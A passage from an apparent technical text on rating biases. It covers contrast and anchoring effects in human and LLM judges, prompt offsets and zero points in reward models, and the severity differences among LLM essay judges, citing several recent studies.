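Range-frequency theory describes the effect of the whole set, but the order of the items can matter too. A contrast effect pushes a score away from the standard of the preceding items, so a mediocre essay scores higher after weak ones. An assimilation effect pulls the score toward that standard, so the same essay would score lower. Numerical anchoring pulls a judgment toward a number and requires no neighboring item. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. Their estimates were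 25% after the 10 and 45% after the 65.

Controlled experiments with medical examiners have found sizable contrast effects. Typically, some examiners watch good performances and others poor ones, then all score the same borderline performances. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews three such experiments on assessments of trainee doctors. Contrast typically shifted scores by 0.6 standard deviations. It accounted for 24% of the variance in scores, compared with 18% for the examiners' consistent severity or leniency.

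Yeates and colleagues then looked for contrast in a real exam, in which 113 students at Keele University's medical school performed clinical tasks. Between live students, examiners scored videos of student performances on a scale from 6 to 27. The same video came early in the session for some examiners and late for others, and it followed stronger performances for some and weaker ones for others. The standard of the preceding performances made no detectable difference, but the videos averaged 19.9 points early in the session and 18.6 late. Examiners had become stricter as the session went on, a form of the drift described in the previous section.

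The exam's design may explain why contrast did not appear. Examiners knew the correct diagnosis and had prompts specific to each task, while the earlier experiments used more general scales. The exam was also a weaker test of contrast, because its examiners saw an ordinary mixture of students rather than a run of clearly good or clearly poor ones.

Professional essay raters can show the opposite effect. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analyzed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to randomly assigned English essays from a Chinese university entrance exam. After adjusting for each student's results on the rest of the English test, they compared every score with the nine scores the same rater had given just before it. On the 20-point scale, an essay got 1.8 points more when all nine were high than when none were. Nine high scores in a row were rare,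 but the much more common difference between four high scores and one was still worth about 0.6 points.

The effect ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 points across raters and was smaller among the more experienced ones. However, Zhao and colleagues measured the scores of the previous essays, not their quality. A rater who is lenient for half an hour will give a run of high scores whether or not one essay influences the next, so some of the apparent assimilation may be short-term drift.

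Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when items resemble each other and when judges are confident or too tired to compare carefully. These conditions all applied to their raters, who spent five days on essays about the same pictures. Most of the older experiments that found contrast used untrained raters and few essays. Because the direction of the effect depends on the situation, there is no standard correction for order, and one designed for contrast would make assimilation worse. If several raters score each response, giving each rater a different random order at least spreads the effect over all the responses.

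### An earlier score in the judge's context

An LLM judge usually scores each item in a fresh call, with no access to the items it scored before, so its standard cannot drift from one item to the next. But the context, meaning all the text the model receives in a call, can include reference answers, scored examples and records of earlier scoring as well as the item and the judge's instructions. For instance, a program may ask a model to revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and give the judge each new version along with the rejected version's score.

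*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether notes about revisions and earlier scores change the ratings given by eight judge models. The models scored 20 answers of moderate to good quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 5 with a pass mark of 4. In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the criteria. In the second, the judge also saw a note that the answer was a revision. In the third, the note also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. The answers were the same in all three conditions, so a judge that ignored the notes would give the same average score in each.

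The table compares the third condition with the first, based on about 185,000 valid scores in all.

| Judge model | Change in mean score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
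| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The increases in acceptance for the last two models are within the margin of error. Newer and stronger judges may respond differently, but larger models were not always less affected here, as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model shifted less than the 70-billion one. The effect was weakest for code review, where scores changed by −0.05 points on average, compared with about −0.3 for each of the other kinds of task.

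Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, but it may differ from the wheel-of-fortune effect. If the number itself pulled the score, an earlier 1.0 should lower it more than an earlier 3.9. When GPT-4.1 rated one piece of creative writing, the value of the earlier score made almost no difference, and any earlier score moved the first digit of the new one from 5 to 4. When it rated one summary, the new score did rise with the earlier one, by about 0.27 points per point. A judge might also treat a record of failure as evidence about the answer, which would be reasonable if the record were genuine. The third condition adds an attempt number as well as a score, and Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating this explanation from anchoring would require the same note with an irrelevant number in it. They tested only failing scores, so the experiment does not show whether a high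 earlier score raises the next one.

Whatever the mechanism, the resulting scores are not comparable with scores from a clean context. If the shift for Claude-4.5-Sonnet carried over to a real revision, the revised answer would have to be 0.7 points better to match the first draft's score. When a second score depends on the first, agreement between them also overstates the judge's reliability.

Earlier judgments also affected labels. In one test, GPT-4.1 sorted 441 messages from a compliance system into three categories, and its answers were checked against labels people had already assigned. An older classifier had labelled 222 of the messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. On the other 219 messages, showing it a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

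Telling the judge to ignore the record did not reliably help. On the messages, a warning removed the average loss of accuracy. On the summary that GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 5, a similar warning stopped the score from rising with the earlier one but left it 0.46 points too low, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the gap to 0.63. The obvious solution is to leave the earlier score out of the context when the judge does not need it. The case is less clear for human raters, because people whose individual ratings are noisy can use an earlier score to calibrate their own.

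### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

Parts of the context that look harmless can also shift a rating. While evaluating a financial advice assistant, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's instructions changed the scores of other, unrelated answers. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they then tested three kinds of change on five judge models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, two sizes of Qwen3 and Mistral Small). They reversed or shuffled the descriptions of the five scores, replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals, and added a reference answer with a score attached.

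On BiGGen Bench, a benchmark with 2,780 human-scored responses, listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of the smaller Qwen3 model's. Using letter grades changed 18% to 31% of scores, depending on the model, and using Roman numerals changed 17% to 33%. Including a reference answer with a score of 5 changed 35% to 46%. The average size of the change in GPT-4o's scores, counting unchanged scores as 0, was 0.29 points with the reversed order and 0.56 points with the reference answer.

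These figures probably include some random variation. Li and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to 0 so that each score would be the same every time. But other researchers have found that a current model's scores still vary at that setting, and Li and colleagues do not report how many scores change when the instructions stay the same. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Reversing the order changed almost a quarter of GPT-4o's scores on BiGGen Bench, but the rank correlation between its scores and human scores moved only from 0.57 to 0.58.

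Reference answers with scores from 1 to 4 had a more systematic effect. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models tended to give the response a score close to that of the reference, much as human raters do under assimilation. References with a score of 5 did not have this effect, and they led to some of the highest correlations with human scores, so Li and colleagues recommend using only full-mark references. However, the full-mark answers came from the benchmarks, while Li and colleagues had language models write the others. The text of the reference therefore changed along with its score, and we cannot tell from the experiment which of the two influenced the judges.

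### Does a scored example help?

Some developers add scored examples, hoping to make the judge's scores more consistent. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this with GPT-5.4 on 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each query has one correct response and three worse ones. The judge scored each response separately from 1 to 10, and Lail and Markham counted a success only when the correct response scored higher than all three others. Before scoring, the judge saw a randomly chosen example from another query and the score the same model had given it.

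| Example in the context | One call per response | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category of task | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, examples raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, which is within the baseline's margin of error of about 2.1 points. An example from another category worked as well as a good response from the same one, so any real gain does not come from knowledge of the task. Averaging eight calls without an example helped far more, and adding an example to the average made almost no difference. Averaging raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1% even at temperature 0, so repeated calls must have given different scores.

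This test measures whether the judge picks the best of four responses to one query. The judge scored all four beside the same example, so any shift that the example causes equally in all of them cancels out. The results therefore do not show whether examples make a 7 on one query equivalent to a 7 on another. Examples might even make scores less comparable across queries. Each query had its own random example, and if the judge's scores move toward the example's score, as Li and colleagues observed with reference answers, different examples add a different prompt offset to each query. Using the same examples for every query avoids this source of variation, although a fixed example may still affect some queries more than others.

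## How the prompt enters the score

Even when a judge works with the same instructions and examples throughout, its average score can differ from prompt to prompt. The usual way to study this is to split each score into two parts:

score = prompt mean + deviation

The prompt mean is the average score of the responses to one prompt, and a response's deviation is its score minus the prompt mean. The between-prompt variance is the variance of the prompt means, and the within-prompt variance is the average squared deviation. If every prompt has the same number of responses, these two add to the total variance.

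The prompt mean includes both the prompt offset and the average quality of the responses, so it may be high because the responses are good.

### High correlation, wrong choices

In this example, a judge scores two responses to each of three prompts. The judge's scores and the reference labels have the same mean on every prompt.

| Prompt | Response | Reference label | Judge's score | Prompt mean | Deviation of label | Deviation of judge's score |
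|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | F | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | G | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | H | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | I | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | J | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The judge prefers the worse response on every prompt, yet its scores correlate with the labels at 0.92. The deviations from the prompt means correlate at −1, but they account for only 4% of the variance, so the agreement on those means outweighs them. The judge is therefore perfect for keeping the best third of the six responses, because it ranks E and F highest, but worse than chance for choosing the best response to each prompt.

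### Landesberg's benchmark

Landesberg's study of best-of-n selection measured both parts on real data. Its main test used 5,000 prompts, each with four responses written by Llama models. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter model. The judge scored each response on its own, from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared each score with a reference label for that response.

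Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. This helps explain why the correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts.

The judge captured 21.0% of the possible selection gain, a share Landesberg calls recovery. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, only slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. One reason was that it used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to about 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. When it gave different scores, it agreed with the labels about which response was better 67.6% of the time.

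Landesberg then tested five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge model | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge had a higher correlation overall than within prompts, but the size of the gap varied. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower one within prompts.

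The gap also depends on the prompts and responses in the test. On 512 math problems with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. Only 30% of the variance in those labels was between problems. In the main benchmark, adding a deliberately bad fifth response to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. Readers can therefore learn little about a judge from an overall correlation without a description of the test set.

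There is some doubt about what the main result measures. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same benchmark, but with labels from GPT-5 rather than people, and with GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge. Landesberg's later study names GPT-5 as the judge. In a pilot with 40 prompts from that study, however, GPT-5 reached a recovery of 79.8%, while GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of 0.49 and 0.29 in a separate test, very close to the main result. The 21% may therefore describe GPT-4.1-nano, so it is not a safe estimate of what GPT-5 can do.

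Noise in the labels would also widen the gap between the overall correlation and the correlation within prompts. Landesberg and Narayan's labelling model scored each response only once, with some randomness in its output. Suppose this noise made up 10% of the total variance in the labels. Averaging four labels per prompt removes most of it, so noise would account for about 3% of the variance in the prompt means but about 40% of the variance within prompts. Even a perfect judge would then correlate less with the labels within prompts than overall.

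### Scoring separately or comparing directly

Ties can hide distinctions that a judge model is able to make. To find out how often this happens, Landesberg took 7,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt and had the same judge both score the responses separately and compare them directly.

| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

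In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied although the labels differed. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%, so the responses in most of these ties could be told apart. The recovery figures in the table are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response that was easy to reject.

Direct comparison did not keep this advantage in a stricter test with four responses per prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, comparing all six possible pairs gave a recovery of 12.3% over 100 prompts, against 26.2% for separate scores. With GPT-5, recovery over 40 prompts was 68.6% for pairs and 79.8% for separate scores. These samples are small, but the results justify testing both methods on the actual selection task before choosing one. Direct comparison within prompts also gives no mean score for each prompt, so it cannot be used to filter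 a dataset across prompts.

### What a prompt mean contains

A prompt's mean score may be low because the answers are worse, either because the question is hard or because the models are weak on its topic. It may also be low because of a prompt offset, where the judge marks answers down for the prompt's topic or wording. The judge's standard may also change with the prompt, so a judge that is more lenient on hard questions may give an 8 to work that would get a 5 on another prompt.

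A rating standard that shifts between prompts can create false differences in scores, but it can also hide real ones, for example when raters judge each prompt's responses only against each other. A small variance between prompts therefore does not prove that scores are comparable. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts, reports that differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in human helpfulness ratings in the HelpSteer validation data, but near zero in the HelpSteer2 validation data. The HelpSteer2 prompts may have received equally good answers, or the raters may have adjusted their standard to each prompt.

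Separating these explanations requires information beyond the scores. For math or programming, a researcher can compare the scores that correct answers receive on easy and hard problems. If correctness is all that should count, these scores should be equal, and any difference shows that the judge's standard depends on the problem. This test does not work for poems or advice, which have no answer key.

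Another approach is to keep the response and change the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescore each response with three paraphrases of its prompt, with one generic instruction in its place, and with wrong prompts. The paraphrases have the same meaning as the original, so a consistent change in score must come from the wording. If differences between groups of responses persist under the generic instruction, they come from the text of the responses, though that text can reveal the topic as well as the quality. Wrong prompts test whether the model uses the prompt at all, since a good answer to a different question should score badly.

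A statistical test of whether a reward model's scores reflect the prompt, and not only the response's human rating, uses the ratings of other responses to the same prompt. Suppose people rate two responses to different prompts at 3, but the other responses average 4 on the first prompt and 2 on the second. If the model consistently gives higher scores to responses like the first, its scores reflect something about the prompt beyond the human rating. This need not be a bias, because a single human rating is noisy, and a response may be better than its rating suggests when other responses to the same prompt are rated highly.

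The evidence indicates that prompt means reflect at least some real differences in quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimate of the prompt mean from reward models' scores on HelpSteer, the responses the models selected had lower human ratings. However, people can share a reward model's preference for certain topics, so agreement with human ratings does not rule out that the prompt shifts both sets of scores regardless of response quality.

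### Why same-prompt comparisons leave the zero point free

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard method, which uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

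P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. Now add an amount c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x. This amount can be any function of the prompt, such as +5 for poems and −3 for tax questions. The difference becomes

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

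Since c(x) cancels, every preference probability stays the same. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning, and so do scores of 7 and 6. The training data fit both sets of scores equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. But a filter that keeps scores above 5 would discard both responses under the first set and keep both under the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model trained on comparisons is "not an absolute measurement device".

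Prompts raise the same problem as raters who share no work. The Bradley-Terry model can place all the players in a tournament on one scale, with a single free constant, if a chain of matches connects them. Responses to different prompts are never compared with each other, so each prompt has a separate scale with its own free constant.

The free constants cause problems even within a single prompt when a developer combines several reward models. Suppose three models score responses A and B as follows.

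| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Response B | 1 | 11 | −9 | 1 |

Two of the three models prefer B, but the median favors A. Model 1's score is always the median because the offsets put one of the other models far above it and the other far below. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore call the median and the minimum meaningless when models have different offsets. In *Helping or Herding?*, they add a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. For a given difference between the scores, the penalty is smallest when they are equally far above and below zero, such as +0.5 and −0.5.

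The penalty gives all the models the same convention for the zero point, which an ensemble needs, but it does not make scores comparable across prompts. It pulls the average score of two excellent responses and the average score of two terrible ones toward the same value, which shrinks the differences in average quality that a filter would need.

### Why ratings fix the zero point

A reward model trained to predict ratings does not have this freedom. The usual training objective is to minimize the mean squared difference between scores and ratings. As Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show, this error has two parts for the responses to any one prompt:

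mean squared error = variance of the errors within the prompt + (mean score − mean rating)²

Adding c(x) to all the scores leaves the first part unchanged but alters the second. If the mean score and the mean rating are both 3, adding 2 to every score increases the error by 4. For a given prompt, only the value of c(x) that makes the two means equal minimizes the error. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same point about models trained on labels for individual responses, such as whether a text is toxic or factually accurate.

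A model trained on ratings learns its zero point from the raters, along with any prompt offset in their ratings. If they mark every poem a point too high, the model learns to do the same. If a different person rated each prompt, differences in severity between raters become differences between prompts. Training on ratings therefore determines which number the model should output, but these numbers are comparable across prompts only if the ratings were.

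In practice, models trained on comparisons also output some offset for every prompt, because a network has to produce a definite number. The same weights process every prompt, so the offset isn't drawn at random for each one. If accurate answers win on many prompts, the network may learn to score accurate answers higher everywhere, and a prompt whose answers are all accurate will then have a high mean. This can produce useful differences between prompts that the training objective doesn't require. Three of the six main reward models in *Poolwise* were trained on pairwise preferences, and their prompt means also helped them select better responses. But such differences aren't guaranteed to be useful, and two models that rank the responses to every prompt identically can still give high scores to different prompts.

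### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters can connect the separate tournaments by comparing responses to different prompts. Adding c(x) then changes the difference between two scores by c(x₁) − c(x₂), which is zero only if both prompts have the same offset. If a chain of comparisons connects all the prompts, the only offset left undetermined is a single constant added to every score in the dataset. This constant doesn't affect rankings or filters that keep a fixed share of responses.

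In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) propose such comparisons for a different reason, to get more accurate labels. They assume that a rater is more likely to choose the better response when the difference in quality is large. In their main example, the probability of a correct label is σ(β × difference), where β measures the rater's ability. The rater guesses when β = 0, and the labels approach perfect accuracy as β grows.

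Sun and colleagues then assume that the quality of responses to each prompt follows a normal distribution with its own mean. Two responses to the same prompt differ only because of the spread around that mean, while responses to different prompts also differ because their means do. On average, pairs from different prompts therefore differ in quality at least as much as pairs from the same prompt, and their labels are at least as accurate. They also prove this for other symmetric distributions with a single peak, provided that accuracy rises with the difference in quality at a diminishing rate.

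Their figures show the rough size of the effect. With β = 1 and a within-prompt variance of 1, raters label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompt means are also normally distributed and account for 75% of the total variance, about the share in Landesberg's benchmark, pairs from different prompts behave like same-prompt pairs with a variance of 4. Raters label 77.8% of those correctly.

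Many of the additional correct labels record only that an answer to an easy question is better than an answer to a hard one, which helps little in choosing between two answers to the hard question. Only testing can show whether the trade is worthwhile.

Sun and colleagues tested whether reward models learn better from comparisons across prompts or from same-prompt comparisons. They used prompts from two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and generated responses with three small language models and their fine-tuned versions. An existing reward model replaced human raters, with noise added to imitate their mistakes. For each condition, the researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 comparisons, used them to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the choices with the existing reward model. Training on comparisons across prompts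 led to better choices overall.

The gain from comparing responses across prompts depended on how much the responses to each prompt differed. In one variant, the researchers generated ten responses per prompt and paired the two middle-ranked ones. Same-prompt comparisons then often failed to produce a useful reward model, while comparisons across prompts still worked. The advantage shrank when they paired the best response with the worst. Randomly chosen pairs differed about as little as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data may have the same problem.

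These experiments do not test whether the resulting scores are comparable across prompts, because choosing the best of 500 responses to one prompt depends only on how those responses' scores differ from one another. The simulated rater is also a limitation. A reward model can compare responses to different prompts by subtracting their scores, but if it was itself trained on same-prompt comparisons, its training never determined the prompt offsets that affect the result.

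Comparing responses to different prompts is also ambiguous for a person. Someone choosing between a decent sonnet and a good explanation of a tax rule could ask which response meets its request better, which is more impressive given the difficulty, or which would be more useful to have. The answers can differ, so the raters' instructions would need to state which kind of quality counts. The rater may also just prefer poetry, and a rater who marks every poem a point higher will tend to choose poems in comparisons too. Comparisons across prompts give a reward model a common zero point, but they also bring back the rater's prompt offset, which cancels when both responses answer the same prompt.

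### A reward model trained on users' reactions

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on conversations from WildChat, a large collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, without using comparisons or hired raters. A language model read each user's next message and classified their reaction to the previous response. Peng and colleagues discarded the reactions that remained neutral or unclear, which left about 186,000 responses in four categories, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4).

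The model was trained by ordinal regression to predict the probability that a reaction lies above each boundary between categories. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If a response has a 90% chance of a reaction above 1, a 70% chance of one above 2 and a 20% chance of one above 3, its score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 2.8. Training does not assume that the steps between categories are equal, but the final score treats them as equal. Because each label belongs to a single response, the labels fix the zero point, and adding an offset to a prompt's scores would make the predictions worse.

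To test comparability, Peng and colleagues collected 948 responses from other WildChat conversations, each with a positive or negative user reaction. They measured how often a response with a positive reaction scored higher than one with a negative reaction, whether or not the two answered the same prompt. WildReward did significantly better than reward models trained on same-prompt comparisons. But it had an advantage, because the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and nearly the same labelling process as its training data. A model can also do well on this test by predicting which kinds of request tend to annoy users, without judging the responses.

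Users' reactions also depend on the prompt. When a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, users often complained, so good responses to such prompts received low labels. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 of these labels. Without the correction, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on a test of justified refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Each user also reacts only to answers to their own prompts, so a demanding user and a prompt that attracts poor answers can look the same in the data.

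WildReward showed no clear advantage in an outside test of selection across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to pick the top 30% of responses in HelpSteer, which people had rated 3.24 out of 4 on average. The selections of the study's six main reward models averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. WildReward may better predict how chatbot users react, but on this dataset its shared zero point did not lead to better selections than the offsets that other models had acquired without being trained for comparability.

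## How LLM judges use a rating scale

An LLM judge usually gets its scale from a line in its instructions, such as a request for a score from 1 to 10. A general-purpose model has rarely been trained on what a 7 on that particular scale means, so the level and spread of the scores depend heavily on the model. Researchers can measure these differences with the methods developed for human raters, and often with better data, because every judge can score every response several times.

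### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) audited 12 language models as if they were exam markers, using 977 essays in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Brazilian students wrote the Portuguese essays as practice for the ENEM, a national high school exam that awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, or 1,000 in total. The English essays came from four prompts in ASAP, a public collection with scores from two trained raters per essay. Each model scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

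| Judge | Portuguese: mean difference from human scores (points) | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: mean difference from human scores (% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | −16.7 |
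| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge scored 219 points higher on average than the most severe one, although their correlations with human scores were similar (0.50 and 0.53). The human scores came from online essay-correction platforms with no record of who gave them, so a judge that scores 189 points below them is not necessarily 189 points too harsh. The 219-point gap between the two judges, however, does not depend on the human scores.

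On the English essays, the gap between the most lenient and the most severe judge was 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the prompt. The two human ratings differed by only about 1% on average. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with one pair of human ratings is unfair, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much. Even this may overstate the contrast, because if several people supplied each set of human ratings, their individual differences in severity would largely cancel out in the averages.

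A judge's severity also changed with the rubric. When 11 of the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five, their severity shifted by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. Rewording the Portuguese rubric mostly preserved the order of the judges from lenient to severe, but rewording the English one did not.

### Why correlation misses severity

A constant difference in severity between a judge and a human does not change the correlation between their scores, because correlation uses only each score's distance from the mean of its own set. The strict and lenient raters of responses A to D are an example. Mean squared error does increase with a difference in severity, because it includes the square of the difference between the two mean scores.

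For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the square root of this error was 243 points. Removing the mean difference of −189 would lower it to √(243² − 189²), or about 153. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same calculation lowers it only from 183 to about 181. Llama's uncorrected scores are therefore closer to the human scores, but Sonnet's are closer once each judge's average is corrected. After this correction, the most severe of the 12 judges has the smallest error and the most lenient has the largest. The correlations don't show that the better choice of judge depends on whether a correction is possible.

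Weighted kappa, which measures exact and near agreement, is affected by how severely a judge rates, but a low value can have other causes and does not show whether the judge is too harsh or too lenient.

Severity may also vary with the quality of the essay. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact, because an essay with a very low human score may have been marked too low by chance, and any second rating will tend to be higher. To remove the artifact, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human rating and measured the judges' severity against the other. The judges were still more lenient on weak essays than on strong ones for two of the four prompts. They showed no such pattern on another prompt and the opposite pattern on the fourth,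 which asked for long narratives.

### New versions and failed predictions

The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Change in mean score (points out of 1000) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
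| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

A school that replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as its judge would see its students' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing stayed the same. It is hard to predict which way an update will shift scores, since the previous Sonnet update made the judge more lenient.

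Several of the pre-registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected new versions to change severity but not agreement with human scores, yet agreement changed detectably in four of the five version pairs. Sunkavalli also predicted that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with the human scores. The correction reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 in weighted kappa, and random corrections could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test could therefore have missed a moderate effect.

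Sunkavalli also predicted that judges would match the accuracy of a second trained rater. The best judge did so on only one of the four English prompts.

Halo occurs when one overall impression determines several scores. When LLM judges and two trained human raters scored the same English essays on the same traits, no judge showed more halo than the more affected human rater. The planned comparison had suggested that judges showed more halo than trained raters, but it compared judges' scores for Portuguese essays with human scores for English ones. Scoring each of the five competencies in a separate call roughly halved the halo in the six cheaper judges tested.

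### What a few human-scored essays repair

In a later, exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli corrected each judge using a sample of essays with human scores. The simplest method calculates the average difference between the human and judge scores in the sample, then adds it to the judge's other scores. The table shows the root mean squared error on new essays, averaged over the 12 judges.

| Correction | Error (points out of 1000) |
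|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Constant, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Constant, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Constant, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Straight line, from 100 essays | 154 |

Ten essays are enough to get most of the benefit of correcting the scores by a constant, and going from 30 to 100 hardly helps. A straight line also corrects the spread of the scores, but its advantage over the constant is within the margin of error. Most of the error remains with every method, because it comes from disagreement about particular essays and from noise in the human scores.

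This leftover error matters at a pass mark. With a mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. Correcting Nova Lite's scores with 100 essays reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite human scores below the mark. The corrected scores still gave a different result from the human scores for about one essay in four, so Sunkavalli considers none of the judges fit to make pass or fail decisions alone.

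Small samples work better for detecting a new version. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would reveal each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between the Opus models would take about 100 essays.

### Crowding and ties

Many judges use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, but some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. A judge can overlook what a response lacks when there is no other response to compare it with.

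Crowding produces ties. For four of the judges, the table shows how often the separate scores ranked the two responses as GPT-4 had.

| Judge | Scale | Same order | Tied | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 1–5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
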